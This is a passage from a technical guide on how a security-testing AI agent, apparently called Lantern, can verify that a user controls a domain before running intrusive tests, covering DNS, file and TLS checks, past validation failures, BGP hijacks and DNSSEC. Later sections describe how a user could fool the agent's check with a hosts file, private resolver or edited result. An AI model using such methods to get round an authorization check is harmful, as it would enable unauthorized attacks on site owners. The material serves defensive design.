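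Lantern can't detect the trick from the DNS, so it has to make the record's meaning clear to the administrator. A random string at shop.example could be for anything, like the unnamed value at twitter.com. To add the sample record above, the administrator must enter a name containing "intrusive-test" and "lantern-challenge", which a newsletter company has no obvious reason to request. The service's name alone may not be enough of a warning, since administrators don't recognise every supplier and the attacker can describe Lantern as the newsletter's "delivery partner", but the attacker would find "intrusive-test" harder to explain.

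This works only if Lantern treats each purpose separately. If it also offers a summary of a site's public pages under the label "_site-summary", an attacker will ask for that harmless-looking record and then try to use it for an intrusive test. The verifier should accept the record only for summaries.

The purpose belongs in the record's name. Sahib and colleagues considered putting it in the text instead, but saw that this could be abused. The attacker could add "scope=read-only" to the text before sending it to the administrator, who would be reassured. If Lantern's software skips attributes it doesn't recognise, the record would still pass for whatever the attacker requested. The attacker can't change the name because Lantern checks only the name it specified. Lantern should also reject a record whose text contains anything it didn't issue.

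DNS providers can help by restricting who may use a label. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) describes a DNS service that allows TXT records at _acme-challenge only for ACME. An ordinary provider won't know Lantern's label, so Lantern could borrow an idea from the Public Suffix List and include a link in the record to a page about the request. The page could show the administrator who asked for the test, what it would involve and how to object. Since anyone can read DNS records, the page shouldn't reveal the user's identity publicly. It could show the details only after the visitor signs in, or give a contact at Lantern.

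None of these measures stops an administrator from pasting whatever record a supplier sends. A clear label probably prevents many relay attacks, but none of these sources gives a figure. The agent's operator has good reason to also confirm the request with the company before running a test that could do serious damage.

### Delegation through a CNAME record

A certificate authority may ask for a new token every few weeks, and few administrators want to edit the DNS that often. They can delegate the task with a CNAME record. Suppose the shop's hosting company, Harbour, offers to answer Lantern's challenges on the shop's behalf. The shop adds the first of these records once, and Harbour adds the second whenever Lantern issues a token:

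```
_intrusive-test._lantern-challenge.shop.example. IN CNAME
    4be17d…c07a.dcv.harbour.example.

4be17d…c07a.dcv.harbour.example. IN TXT
    "token=9f2c4e81b7d05a3366e1c8f40b9a7d52"
```

When Lantern looks up the shop's record, the DNS redirects the query to Harbour's domain, where Lantern finds the token. Harbour can answer this one kind of challenge but can't change anything else in the shop's DNS, so this is much safer than giving Harbour the password.

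The long string at the start of Harbour's name is also a token. Harbour issued it to the shop, and its appearance in the shop's DNS shows Harbour that this customer controls shop.example. Harbour should write the token in hexadecimal or base32 rather than base64, because base64 depends on the difference between capital and small letters, which the DNS ignores in names.

Lantern learns less from this check than from a direct one. The check shows that Harbour could publish the token today, and that someone with control of the shop's DNS once pointed the name to Harbour with a record that is still in place. It doesn't show that Lantern's user is the customer who set this up. If Harbour published any token that any customer sent it, another Harbour customer could pass the check for shop.example. Sahib and colleagues therefore require the intermediary to keep track of which user and domain each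 token belongs to. Lantern can't inspect those records, so it has to trust Harbour.

Services also differ in how they use CNAME records. In the examples from Sahib and colleagues' survey, Amazon's certificate service uses three random values: one makes the record's name unique, one in the CNAME target shows that the customer controlled the DNS when creating the record, and one is the token that the authority checks. DigiCert and Fastly put a token in the target, while the Akamai example has a fixed target with no token. DocuSign uses CNAME records without delegating anything. Its customers create a record that has a random 32-digit value as its name and points to DocuSign's own domain. For certificates, *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026) proposes a standing record that names the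 authority and the account, which would remove much of the need to delegate.

A verifier can also follow a CNAME record that nobody meant as a delegation. Some administrators create a wildcard record, such as *.shop.example, that sends every otherwise unused name to a hosting platform. Lantern's query for _intrusive-test._lantern-challenge.shop.example could then lead to the platform, and whoever can publish TXT records at the target could pass the check. To detect this, the verifier can look up a second, random name under shop.example. If that name leads to the same target, the shop probably has a wildcard and hasn't knowingly delegated the check. The researchers who studied CDNs similarly used random names to filter wildcards out of their data.

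Delegation suits certificates because the hosting company often needs the certificate to do its job, but the company may have no authority to approve an intrusive test of the shop. The DNS reply shows any CNAME records that were followed, so Lantern can refuse them for high-risk tests and ask for a TXT record in the shop's own DNS.

### Caching delays

Honest users often fail the check at first because the verifier looks for the record too early. Most software sends DNS queries to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and keeps a copy to answer later queries. If a record doesn't exist, the resolver stores that result too, for a period set by the domain's settings.

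Suppose shop.example lets resolvers store a negative answer for an hour. Lantern looks for the record at 10:00, before the user has added it, and its resolver stores the negative answer. The user adds the record at 10:01. Lantern checks again every few minutes but gets the stored answer until 11:00. The user, who can see the record in their control panel, concludes that Lantern is broken.

Lantern can avoid most of this by waiting for the user to report that the record is ready. It can also run its own resolver and store negative answers only briefly, or clear the stored answer before each query. Sahib and colleagues also allow the verifier to query the domain's authoritative servers, which hold the original records, but it must still check any signatures that protect the answers against forgery. Resolvers may also store a faulty record. If the user publishes a token with a missing character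 and then corrects it, they may return the old version until its TTL runs out, which takes at most five minutes with the 300 seconds in the sample record.

Even the authoritative servers may not all have the new record at once, because a DNS company can take time to copy it between them. Barnes and colleagues therefore tell certificate authorities to retry after a failed query, though there is rarely a reason to retry more than once every 5 or 10 seconds. The check stays in a "processing" state during the retries. The original text contradicted this by requiring any check with an error to become "invalid", a final state, which strictly ruled out retries until a verified correction fixed the error.

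Google's *Verify your domain with a TXT record* warns that a new record can take up to 72 hours to be recognised. It usually takes far less, but some honest users will fail the check if the token expires after an hour. GitHub's seven-day limit allows for slow DNS and for a colleague who is away for a few days. A longer period also gives an attacker more time to persuade an administrator to publish a token, so Lantern might allow a week and tell the user that they can cancel the request at any time.

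An agent may request the record in the middle of a task, and it can't usefully wait three days for it. The verifier should run separately, keep the request open and let the agent resume when the check passes. Otherwise the agent may accept a screenshot of the control panel in place of the record.

### Users who can't change the DNS

Many people who legitimately manage a website have no access to its DNS, often because an IT department makes all the changes. A shop that rents a page under a platform's domain, such as berg.platform.example, usually can't add records there.

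A user with a cooperative IT department can forward Lantern's instructions to it. The instructions should state the purpose of the test in the first line and include a way to ask questions, so that they make sense to someone who has never heard of Lantern. Forwarding them adds a delay but may also be useful, because a second person at the company sees the request and can object. If the user will need many checks, the department can let them add records under Lantern's label only.

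Some users will offer the agent their DNS password so that it can add the record itself. The agent should decline, because the password would also let it redirect the shop's website and email, which is far more power than the test requires. A successful check would then show only that the password works, and a stolen password would work just as well.

A user who can edit the website but not its DNS records can instead put the token in a file on the web server, where the verifier looks for it.

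## Checking control of a website through a placed file

ACME's version of the file check is called http-01. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes it as the most common challenge in use.

### The http-01 check, step by step

Suppose the shop's software requests a certificate for shop.example. The exchange that Barnes and colleagues specify goes like this:

1. The authority sends the software a random token.
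2. The software builds the same key authorization as for dns-01 (token, dot, thumbprint) but doesn't hash it.
3. The software saves this text as a file in the folder /.well-known/acme-challenge/ on the web server, with the token as the file's name.
4. The software tells the authority that the file is ready.
5. The authority looks up the address of shop.example and requests the file over unencrypted HTTP, on port 80.
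6. The authority compares the reply with the key authorization that it computed for itself, ignoring any blank space at the end. If the two match, the shop passes and the software deletes the file.

The request and the reply look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /.well-known/acme-challenge/LoqXcYV8…jxAjEuX0 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/octet-stream

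LoqXcYV8…jxAjEuX0.9jg46WB3…fm21mqTI
```

A port is a number that directs a connection to one of the programs on a machine. Web servers normally use port 80 for unencrypted requests and port 443 for encrypted ones.

Honest users fail this check for different reasons than a DNS check. If shop.example has several servers, the authority may contact any of them, so the file must be on all of them. A firewall may block the request, or the site may require a login before it shows anything.

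Instead of creating a file for each challenge, some administrators set the server to answer any request in that folder by copying the token from the address and adding the thumbprint. Barnes and colleagues discourage this, because a careless version lets an attacker put a script into the address and have the shop's server send it back to a visitor's browser. This setup also weakens the evidence, because the reply shows that someone once put this account's thumbprint into the server's settings, perhaps years ago, but not that anyone responded to today's challenge.

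### Echoed tokens and error pages

Certificate authorities may also use an older style of file check, in the folder /.well-known/pki-validation/. The CA/Browser Forum sets the rules for both:

| | http-01 | pki-validation |
|---|---|---|
| File name | The token | Any name that doesn't contain the whole token |
| Contents | Exactly the key authorization | Must include a random value, or a value computed from the key in the certificate request |
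| First request | HTTP on port 80 | HTTP or HTTPS on port 80, 443, 25 or 22 |
| Status of the reply | 2xx (success) | 2xx (success) |
| Time limit for a random token | 30 days | 30 days |

The rule about the file name dates from 2016, when the forum was drafting an earlier version of this method. In *Pre-Ballot 169*, Bowen (2016) described a real website that redirected requests for unknown pages to its search page, which repeated the requested address in its code. If the address contained the token, the reply did too, even though nobody had placed a file.

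One suggested remedy was to accept only replies with status 200, the code for success, since a missing page should produce a 404. Bowen tested this by requesting a made-up file from 10,000 of the most popular websites. More than 400 returned status 200 anyway, and several of these repeated the token. Bowen concluded that the verifier must look for a value that isn't contained in the one it sends.

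GoDaddy, a large certificate authority, had a check that put the token in the requested address and relied on the status code to reject error pages. On 29 July 2016, a routine code change removed that protection. Many servers repeat the requested address on their "not found" page, so the page would contain the token and anyone could pass the check for those sites. In *Incident Report*, Thayer (2017) announced for GoDaddy that it had counted 8,951 certificates issued without proper validation and knew of no malicious use.

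GoDaddy learned of the fault from Microsoft, which resold its certificates. A Microsoft customer had passed the check for a domain whose DNS record pointed to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. Presumably GoDaddy's machine had answered the request with an error page. In the discussion of Thayer's report, Gervase Markham of Mozilla pointed out that the forum had banned tokens in the request because it foresaw this problem. *New GoDaddy incorrect issuance bug appears to be regression of 2010 issue*, by fred, reports that a user told GoDaddy about a very similar flaw in 2010, after obtaining a certificate for a friend's domain with the friend's consent but without the friend's help.

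http-01 also puts the token in the address, but the expected reply includes the thumbprint, which the request doesn't contain. A builder who copies the layout of http-01 and then searches the reply for the token alone will recreate GoDaddy's bug. The status rule is still worth having as a second safeguard, because an error page can contain almost anything and usually means that the file isn't there.

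### Why the path is fixed

In June 2016 the certificate authority StartCom released a tool called StartEncrypt that let the applicant choose where StartCom would look for the proof. Computest's *StartEncrypt* (2016) explains how an attacker could exploit this on a site such as dropbox.com, where anyone can upload files. The attacker uploads the proof as an ordinary customer and gives StartCom the file's address. StartCom didn't check the type of file either, so on other sites a profile picture could contain the proof. StartCom took the service offline the day Computest reported the problem.

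According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the industry's rules at the time allowed applicants to prove control of a domain by making an agreed change to a web page whose address contained the domain name. Read literally, the rules allowed a change to a page at attacker.example/shop.example to count as proof of control of shop.example.

Both current methods use a folder under /.well-known/, a path that internet standards set aside for software. Websites have little reason to let visitors write there, but Barnes and colleagues warn that if ordinary users of a server can write to that folder, any of them can claim the whole host name.

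Another flaw in StartEncrypt was that its file held only a digital signature, with nothing to identify the signed value or the key. An attacker could copy a signature that the real administrator had left on the site, request a new challenge, and construct a key that made the old signature valid for the new challenge. Andrew Ayer had found the same weakness in a test version of ACME. A verifier avoids it by working out the exact expected text in advance and comparing the file with that text.

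### Redirects and ports

A redirect is a reply that tells the browser to look at another address. Verifiers need to follow some redirects because many websites send every unencrypted request to the encrypted version of the same page, and some companies answer all their challenges from one central server.

StartEncrypt followed redirects to any website. Many sites have a logout page that redirects visitors to an address given in the link, as in shop.example/logout?next=attacker.example. An attacker could name that page as the location of the proof, and StartCom would follow the redirect to the attacker's server. Computest listed google.com, paypal.com and linkedin.com among the exposed sites. Requiring the proof to be at a fixed path prevents this attack, because the attacker can no longer direct the verifier to the logout page.

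The CA/Browser Forum allows a redirect only if the server sends it with status code 301, 302, 307 or 308 and gives the new address in the Location header. Carpenter (2021), in *Discussion Period Begins on Ballot SC44*, proposed this wording to clarify which codes count. The rule excludes redirects written into a page's HTML or scripts, which someone who can edit only the page's text might be able to insert. The new address must begin with http or https and use one of the four permitted ports. Let's Encrypt is stricter. It follows at most ten redirects, only to ports 80 and 443, and never to a bare IP address.

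None of these rules requires the redirect to stay on the same domain. Suppose the shop once moved its blog to another company and set its server to forward every unknown page there. A request for the challenge file would also go to the blog company, and whoever runs the blog company's server could pass the check for shop.example. Before an intrusive test, Lantern could accept only redirects from HTTP to HTTPS on the same name.

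Redirects can also endanger the verifier. An attacker can start a check for a domain they control and redirect the request to an address inside the verifier's private network. If the verifier displays the reply to help the user find the error, the attacker can read a page that the firewall was meant to protect. Barnes and colleagues therefore advise operators to let these requests reach only servers on the public internet. Lantern must check the numerical address before each connection, including after every redirect, because a harmless-looking name can lead to a private address.

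The limit on ports prevents a simpler attack by someone with an ordinary account on the server. On most servers, only an administrator can open a port below 1024, but anyone with an account can run a small web server on a higher one. Between January and April 2015, the certificate authority WoSign let applicants choose any port, so a student with a login on a university machine could have obtained a certificate for the university. A researcher did obtain a certificate for a university by opening a port above 50,000.

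WoSign later listed 72 certificates that it had issued using unusual ports. One participant in the discussion had used port 8080, but his certificate wasn't on the list. Mozilla reports that WoSign then admitted its system hadn't directly recorded the ports. A verifier should log the full address, the port, every redirect, the status code and the reply's contents, or nobody will be able to find the wrong results after a bug is discovered.

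Lantern's version of the check might ask for this file:

```
Address:   http://shop.example/.well-known/lantern-challenge/intrusive-test-61c0e9.txt
Contents:  token=9f2c4e81b7d05a3366e1c8f40b9a7d52
```

The file name includes the purpose, for the same reason as in the DNS record. Its random ending is unrelated to the token, so a server that simply repeats the address won't return the right answer. Lantern compares the whole reply instead of searching it for the token.

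### Who can place the file without being in charge

The hosting company can always pass this check because it runs the machine and can add any file or answer any request. Barnes and colleagues concede that no check from outside can prevent this. A respectable host is unlikely to impersonate its customers, but one of its employees might.

Other customers of the same host are a greater concern. Many websites can share one server and IP address, and the server uses the name in each request to choose the right site. Nick Lamb noted in the discussion of Thayer's report that servers often choose the wrong site for encrypted requests. If the shop hasn't set up encryption, another customer's site may answer instead. This is why http-01 starts on port 80. The pki-validation method permits HTTPS, so an authority that checks over HTTPS needs another way to rule out an answer from another customer's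 site.

A plugin adds a feature, such as a booking calendar, to the software that manages a website's content. It usually runs with the same access as that software, so it can often create files or answer requests for any path. Its author could therefore pass the check for every website that installed it. Content editors normally have less power, because most such software puts their uploads in a separate folder. But an editor who can set up redirects may be able to forward requests for the challenge address to their own server.

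An intruder who has broken into the web server can also pass this check. This matters more for a security-testing agent than for a certificate authority, because an intruder who can upload files to shop.example but can't yet read the customer database could use the agent to find a way to read it.

### A check that shared hosting broke

ACME once had a third challenge, tls-sni-01, which used a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, the browser sends the site's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate.

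The applicant's software used the token to make a certificate for a meaningless name, such as 773c7d.13445a.acme.invalid, and installed it on the web server. The authority looked up the address of shop.example, connected to it and asked for that name. If the server presented the matching certificate, the applicant passed. ACME's designers assumed that only someone who controlled shop.example could decide which certificates its server presented.

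In January 2018 Frans Rosén, an adviser to the security company Detectify, found that this was false at some large hosting providers. Let's Encrypt's *2018.01.09 Issue with TLS-SNI-01 and Shared Hosting Infrastructure* (2018) explains that these providers put many customers on one IP address and let them upload certificates for any name without proving they controlled it. If the shop used such a provider, an attacker could open an account there, request a certificate for shop.example and upload the certificate for the meaningless name to their own account. The authority would connect to the shared address and ask for the meaningless name, without mentioning shop.example, and the provider would present the attacker's certificate.

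Rosén reports in *How I exploited ACME TLS-SNI-01 issuing Let's Encrypt SSL-certs for any domain* that Amazon's CloudFront and the hosting platform Heroku were among the affected services. He blamed the combination of the specification and shared hosting, not Let's Encrypt, which had followed the specification correctly.

Let's Encrypt switched the challenge off soon after his report. It first planned to block the vulnerable providers and restore the challenge within days, but two days later it concluded that there were too many of them (*2018.01.11 Update Regarding ACME TLS-SNI and Shared Hosting Infrastructure*, 2018). Renewals continued to work for a time. The final ACME standard reserves the names tls-sni-01 and tls-sni-02 so that nobody reuses them for something else.

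Its replacement, tls-alpn-01, also works through the encrypted connection. The authority connects to port 443 and asks for shop.example by its real name. It proposes a special protocol, acme-tls/1, through a TLS feature called Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN). The server must agree to that protocol and present a temporary certificate that names shop.example and contains a hash of the key authorization.

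*ACME TLS ALPN Challenge Extension* notes that no server software supported this protocol when the IETF drafted the challenge. An ordinary shared host would therefore fail the check, whatever certificates its customers uploaded. A host has to add support deliberately, and can then make sure customers answer only for their own names. tls-sni-01 had depended on how thousands of companies had already set up their servers for other purposes.

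According to the IETF's *RFC 8737* (2020), the new challenge suits hosting companies and content delivery networks that want to prove control without changing how they handle web requests. It is less useful for Lantern, whose users can upload a file or paste a line of text but rarely change how their server sets up encrypted connections.

### Tokens in a page's HTML

Site-verification tools, such as those that give website managers their search statistics, often accept a token in the HTML of the home page. The user pastes a line like this into the part of the page called the head, which visitors don't see:

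```
<meta name="lantern-site-verification" content="9f2c4e81b7d05a3366e1c8f40b9a7d52">
```

Checking the home page's HTML instead of a placed file helps people who rent a ready-made website and can't upload files to it. But it tests a weaker kind of control, because anyone who can edit that HTML can pass, including a marketing assistant who adds tracking codes.

A meta tag check is also easier to get wrong. The website that Bowen found copied the requested address into two meta tags on its search page. If a verifier accepts a token in any meta tag on any page, an attacker can search the site for the token and submit the address of the results. Lantern should therefore look only at the home page, accept only a tag in the head with exactly the right name, and compare its entire content with the token. It should read the HTML as a browser would, so that a customer review containing the text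 of a meta tag doesn't count.

The certificate authorities' rules once allowed meta tags for domain names, but the wording was unclear. When Ben Wilson asked to register the pki-validation folder, the reviewer in *Request for well-known URI* (2016) couldn't tell whether the tag requirement applied to files as well as web pages. The CA/Browser Forum has since retired that method, and its replacement for domain names accepts only a file. Applicants can still use meta tags when requesting a certificate for an IP address.

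### Choosing between a file and a DNS record

The choice depends on which parts of the system the user can change and on which parts the agent will touch.

| Person | File | Meta tag | DNS record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of the domain's DNS | Yes, by pointing the name to another server | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Hosting company | Yes | Yes | Only if it also runs the DNS |
| Web agency that can upload files | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
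| Plugin author | Often | Often | No |
| Editor of the home page's HTML | Seldom | Yes | No |
| Intruder on the web server | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

A placed file is evidence that someone controls the server currently answering to shop.example, whereas a DNS record is evidence that they control the name itself. Whoever manages the DNS can also pass the file check, by pointing the name to their own server for a few minutes and placing the file there. Control of the server doesn't give control of the DNS, so fewer people can pass a DNS check by accident or abuse. The DNS check is therefore the better default before an intrusive test.

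Lantern could ask for both checks. A contractor with an old DNS login could still pass, but only by diverting the live shop to another server, which its customers and staff might notice. The second check would take an honest shopkeeper a few minutes, or perhaps several days if two departments are involved.

For smaller jobs, a file is often enough and fits the task more closely. If a web agency asks the agent to repair broken links on shop.example, the agency needs to be able to change the site's files but doesn't need access to the DNS. The same file would be poor evidence for a test of the shop's mail server, which may be a different machine run by another company. It would also be poor evidence for a test of other names under the domain, since a file shows control of only one host name.

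## Protecting the check against forged network answers

The DNS check and the file check both rely on the reply coming from the shop's own servers. But Lantern's request crosses networks run by several other companies, and it is usually unencrypted. Someone who can divert the request, or answer it first, can supply the right token without accessing shop.example.

### DNS spoofing and route hijacking

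In DNS spoofing, an attacker sends the verifier's resolver a false reply that appears to come from the shop's DNS server. The resolver accepts the first reply that matches its query, including a 16-bit identification number and the port that sent the query. An attacker on the path between the two servers can read these values, while one elsewhere has to guess them but can send many guesses and needs only one correct guess to arrive before the real reply. The resolver may then store the false record and repeat it to anyone who asks, which is called cache poisoning.

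*How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that certificate authorities can counter these guessing attacks by changing how they run their own DNS lookups. Route hijacking is harder to prevent because it exploits networks that the verifier doesn't run.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. If a network falsely announces the block that contains the shop's server, other networks may send the shop's traffic to that network.

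How far the false route spreads depends mainly on the size of the block the attacker announces. If it is the same block that the shop's hosting company announces, each network chooses between the two routes partly by length. Usually only part of the internet uses the attacker's route, making the hijack local. If the attacker announces a smaller block within the company's block, routers prefer it because it is more specific, and the hijack can be global. Most networks ignore announcements of blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so an attacker can't do this to a block that is already that small.

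Instead of targeting the web server, the attacker can divert traffic for one of the DNS servers that Lantern consults and then answer with a false TXT record or a false address for the shop.

### Attacks on certificate authorities

*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, a 2018 paper by Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues at Princeton University, demonstrated these attacks before any thief is known to have used them. The researchers hijacked traffic to their own domain and addresses and requested certificates as an attacker would. The five largest certificate authorities at the time all issued one. The researchers also studied 1.8 million certificates and found that 72% of the domains were open to a hijack with a smaller address block, which any network could carry out. On average, 70% of networks could succeed with a block of the same size.

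Thieves did the same on 3 February 2022, when they diverted traffic for developers.kakao.com, a site from which the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap loaded part of its web page. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues explain in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* that the attackers first used the hijack to pass the control check at the certificate authority ZeroSSL. With a valid certificate, they could serve altered code over an encrypted connection, and customers' browsers gave no warning. The code sent customers' funds to the attackers. KLAYswap put the loss at 2.2 billion won (about $1.9 million) from 325 wallets in two hours, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack*.

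On 17 August 2022, attackers stole $235,000 from 32 users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, in a hijack that lasted about three hours (Coinbase, *Celer Bridge incident analysis*). Cebeci (2025) writes in *Certificate Authorities validate domains from multiple network locations* that the attackers also obtained a valid certificate for a domain that wasn't theirs.

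Attackers still use route hijacking. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining* that an unknown attacker has been diverting the work of Bitcoin miners on several continents since 20 November.

### DNSSEC and its limits

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a resolver detect forged records. The shop's DNS company signs each set of records with a private key. The registry for names ending in .example publishes a fingerprint of the matching public key and signs that fingerprint with its own key. The DNS root likewise publishes and signs a fingerprint of the registry's key, and resolvers are configured in advance with the root's public key. A validating resolver follows this chain from the root down to the TXT record. An attacker who hijacks the route to the DNS server can send a forged reply but can't produce a valid signature for it, so the resolver rejects it.

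Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum has required certificate authorities to validate DNSSEC from their main location on every lookup for a control check, and has prohibited them from using local policy to disable it. This helps only if the domain's administrator has set up signing, because a validating resolver accepts answers for unsigned domains without authenticating them. Cimaszewski and colleagues examined about a million domains that used Let's Encrypt and found that DNSSEC fully protected only 5.6% of them.

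DNSSEC also protects only the DNS. In a file check, it lets Lantern confirm that it has the right address for shop.example, but an attacker who hijacks the route to that address will still receive the request for the file. And it can't detect a false record from someone with access to the shop's DNS account, because the DNS company will sign that record like any other.

### Checking from several vantage points

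A local hijack gives different answers in different places, so a verifier can detect it by repeating the check from several vantage points. Let's Encrypt put this into production in February 2020. Certificate authorities call it Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC).

The CA/Browser Forum now requires certificate authorities to run checks that use DNS records or placed files from several vantage points on the network. The main vantage point must find the expected value, and enough remote ones must find the same value. Any two vantage points must be at least 500 km apart. They can't share a DNS cache, because one poisoned cache could then give all of them the same false answer. If the authority retries after a failure, it must discard the matching results from earlier attempts. Otherwise, an attacker could hijack a few vantage points at a time until enough results matched.

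With two to five remote vantage points, one may disagree, and with six or more, two may. The forum has raised the minimum in steps:

| From | Remote vantage points | How many must agree with the main one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

For six months before September 2025, authorities had to run the remote checks but could issue a certificate regardless of the result. Since March 2026, the remote vantage points that agree must also be in at least two of the five regions served by the internet's address registries.

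Suppose Lantern follows the December rule, with its main vantage point in Virginia and remote ones in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Stockholm, Tokyo and Singapore. The shop's server is in Germany, in a block of 256 addresses. An attacker who controls a network in Brazil asks Lantern for a file check of shop.example, receives the token and announces the shop's block. Networks in the Americas follow the false route, while the rest keep sending traffic to Germany.

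Lantern's requests from Virginia and São Paulo reach the attacker's server, which returns the token. The other four requests reach the real shop, which has no such file. The check allows only one remote vantage point to disagree, and four do, so it fails, but it would have passed if Lantern had sent a request only from Virginia.

Now suppose the shop's hosting company announces 512 addresses as a single block, and the attacker announces only the half that contains the shop. Routers everywhere prefer the smaller block. All six requests reach the attacker and find the token, so Lantern records a unanimous pass. Adding more vantage points wouldn't help. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, describes a real hijack of this kind, in which the false route spread worldwide and "created a quorum entirely controlled by the attacker".

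The main defence against global hijacks is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block publishes a signed statement that specifies which network may announce the block and how small the announced blocks may be. Networks that check these statements reject the attacker's smaller block. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), more than 55% of address blocks have these statements, but only about 30% of networks check them.

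RPKI doesn't stop an attacker who announces the full block and claims to be a neighbour of the rightful network, because it verifies only where a route ends. But APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) points out that the false claim makes the route longer, so other networks are less likely to choose it. RPKI can therefore reduce a global hijack to a weak local one, which checks from several vantage points have a good chance of detecting. This works only if the RPKI statement is strict. According to Kentik, Amazon, which hosted the service, had published very liberal statements at the time of the Celer Bridge theft, allowing several networks and a range of block sizes.

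Cimaszewski and colleagues found that 89.5% of the blocks an attacker might target either had a valid RPKI statement or were already too small to split. Global hijacks are therefore a real gap, but probably a smaller one than the 72% figure from 2018 suggests.

An attacker can avoid the routing system by taking over a registry. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (October 2026) reports that attackers took over three country registries and obtained 12 unauthorized certificates for Google and YouTube domains. Whoever controls a registry can send every vantage point to the same false DNS server and can replace or remove the key fingerprint that DNSSEC depends on.

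### How much protection this gives

The best measurements come from *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements* (Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rented servers at 32 locations and launched nearly 1,500 real hijacks between April and May 2025, using only addresses they controlled. In each run, one location acted as the victim and another as the attacker. Both announced the same address block, and after five minutes the researchers recorded which location each vantage point reached. The 106 vantage points were in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The researchers also tested Let's Encrypt's and Cloudflare's systems.

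Their measure is resilience, the share of attackers that fail against a given victim:

R = 1 − S / A

A is the number of attackers and S the number that succeed. If 6 of 31 attackers could pass the check for a victim, its resilience would be about 81%. These are some of the results for victims without RPKI:

| Vantage points | Remote ones that may disagree | Median resilience | Average resilience |
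|---|---|---|---|
| Best single one | – | 53% | 50% |
| Let's Encrypt, main and 4 remote | 1 | 82% | 76% |
| Best main and 5 remote, Google | 1 | 92% | 68% |
| Best main and 5 remote, Amazon | 1 | 100% | 87% |
| Cloudflare, 8 | 0 | 97% | 84% |

Even the best-placed single vantage point stops about half the attacks. Several together do much better, but the averages are lower than the medians because some victims remained easy to hijack. The researchers chose the "best" sets using the results of these same attacks, so those figures are probably somewhat too high. When they modelled RPKI use as of May 2025, Let's Encrypt's median rose from 82% to 92%.

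The location of the vantage points matters as well as their number. If each continent has only one and one may disagree, an attacker can ignore any one continent. The researchers found that the strongest sets often had clusters, with one more vantage point in a region than the number allowed to disagree. A sixth remote vantage point adds less than it seems to, because the forum then allows two to disagree, so the attacker must still fool the main vantage point and four others, as with five.

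These experiments covered only local hijacks of a web server. Cimaszewski and colleagues also simulated attacks on DNS servers, which gave an attacker five times as many address blocks to choose from. Including these attacks lowered the median resilience of Let's Encrypt's system from 94.6% to 75.6%. It rose to 88.6% when they included RPKI, and to 96.5% if all of the system's vantage points had to agree. Simulated routes often differ from real ones, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

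### When the user controls the network

If the agent runs the check on the user's own computer, the user can forge the answer without hijacking anything. Every common operating system has a hosts file, which overrides the DNS for any name listed in it. The user adds one line that points shop.example to their own machine, starts a small web server there and puts the token in the right folder. The agent requests the file, finds the token and concludes that the user controls the shop.

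A DNS check is barely harder to fool. The user can point the computer to a resolver they run and add the TXT record there. Requiring encryption doesn't help, because the user can add their own certificate authority to the computer's trusted list. DNSSEC doesn't help either if the user can change the resolver or the root key it trusts.

The same problem arises when an agent runs elsewhere but reaches the internet through the user's proxy, VPN or office network. Many companies legitimately run "split-horizon" DNS, which gives employees different answers from the public. The person who manages it can create an internal shop.example that nobody outside the network can see.

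Lantern should therefore run the lookup on servers and networks that the user doesn't control. The agent on the user's computer may request a check, but it shouldn't report the result, since the user could change "failed" to "passed" before it reaches Lantern. The Lantern service that unlocks the intrusive test should read the result from Lantern's own records. If all the testing tools run on the user's computer, the user can remove the check altogether, so it restrains only people who don't modify the software.

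The agent must also test the system that Lantern checked. If the agent looks up shop.example again inside the user's network, it may get the address of a different machine. Lantern can prevent this by giving the agent the address that Lantern's own servers found and blocking connections to any other address.

Some honest users want to test systems that exist only on a private network, such as stock.shop.example. An outside verifier can't reach such a server, but it can ask for a TXT record in the public DNS of shop.example. A name such as stock.local has no public domain above it, so an outside DNS check can't show who controls it.

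### What a small service can do

Any service that relies on DNS checks should have a validating resolver. It costs almost nothing, because free software such as Unbound can run on the same server as the verifier. If validation fails, the verifier should stop the check and log the error. It should never retry through a resolver that doesn't validate.

Querying the domain's authoritative servers directly, which helps with caching delays, prevents neither route hijacking nor forged replies on the path.

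For file checks, Lantern can request the file over HTTPS and require a valid certificate for shop.example, since most established shops have one. A certificate authority can't require this, because the applicant may not have a certificate yet. To pass Lantern's check, a hijacker would first have to obtain a false certificate, which means getting past an authority's own checks from multiple vantage points. The KLAYswap attackers did obtain a false certificate, but at that time authorities didn't have to check from more than one vantage point.

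Open MPIC is free software for running checks from several vantage points. Sectigo's *Open MPIC* describes it as a joint effort with Princeton. Sharkov (2025), in *A Turn-Key Solution to Protect Against BGP-Based Attacks*, lists a simple web interface and support for checks other than ACME's. Operators run the software in their own cloud accounts. Birge-Lee and colleagues ran it at 27 Amazon locations for their experiment and paid one cent, because Amazon's free allowance covered nearly everything. Cloudflare has offered a hosted alternative since 2019, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

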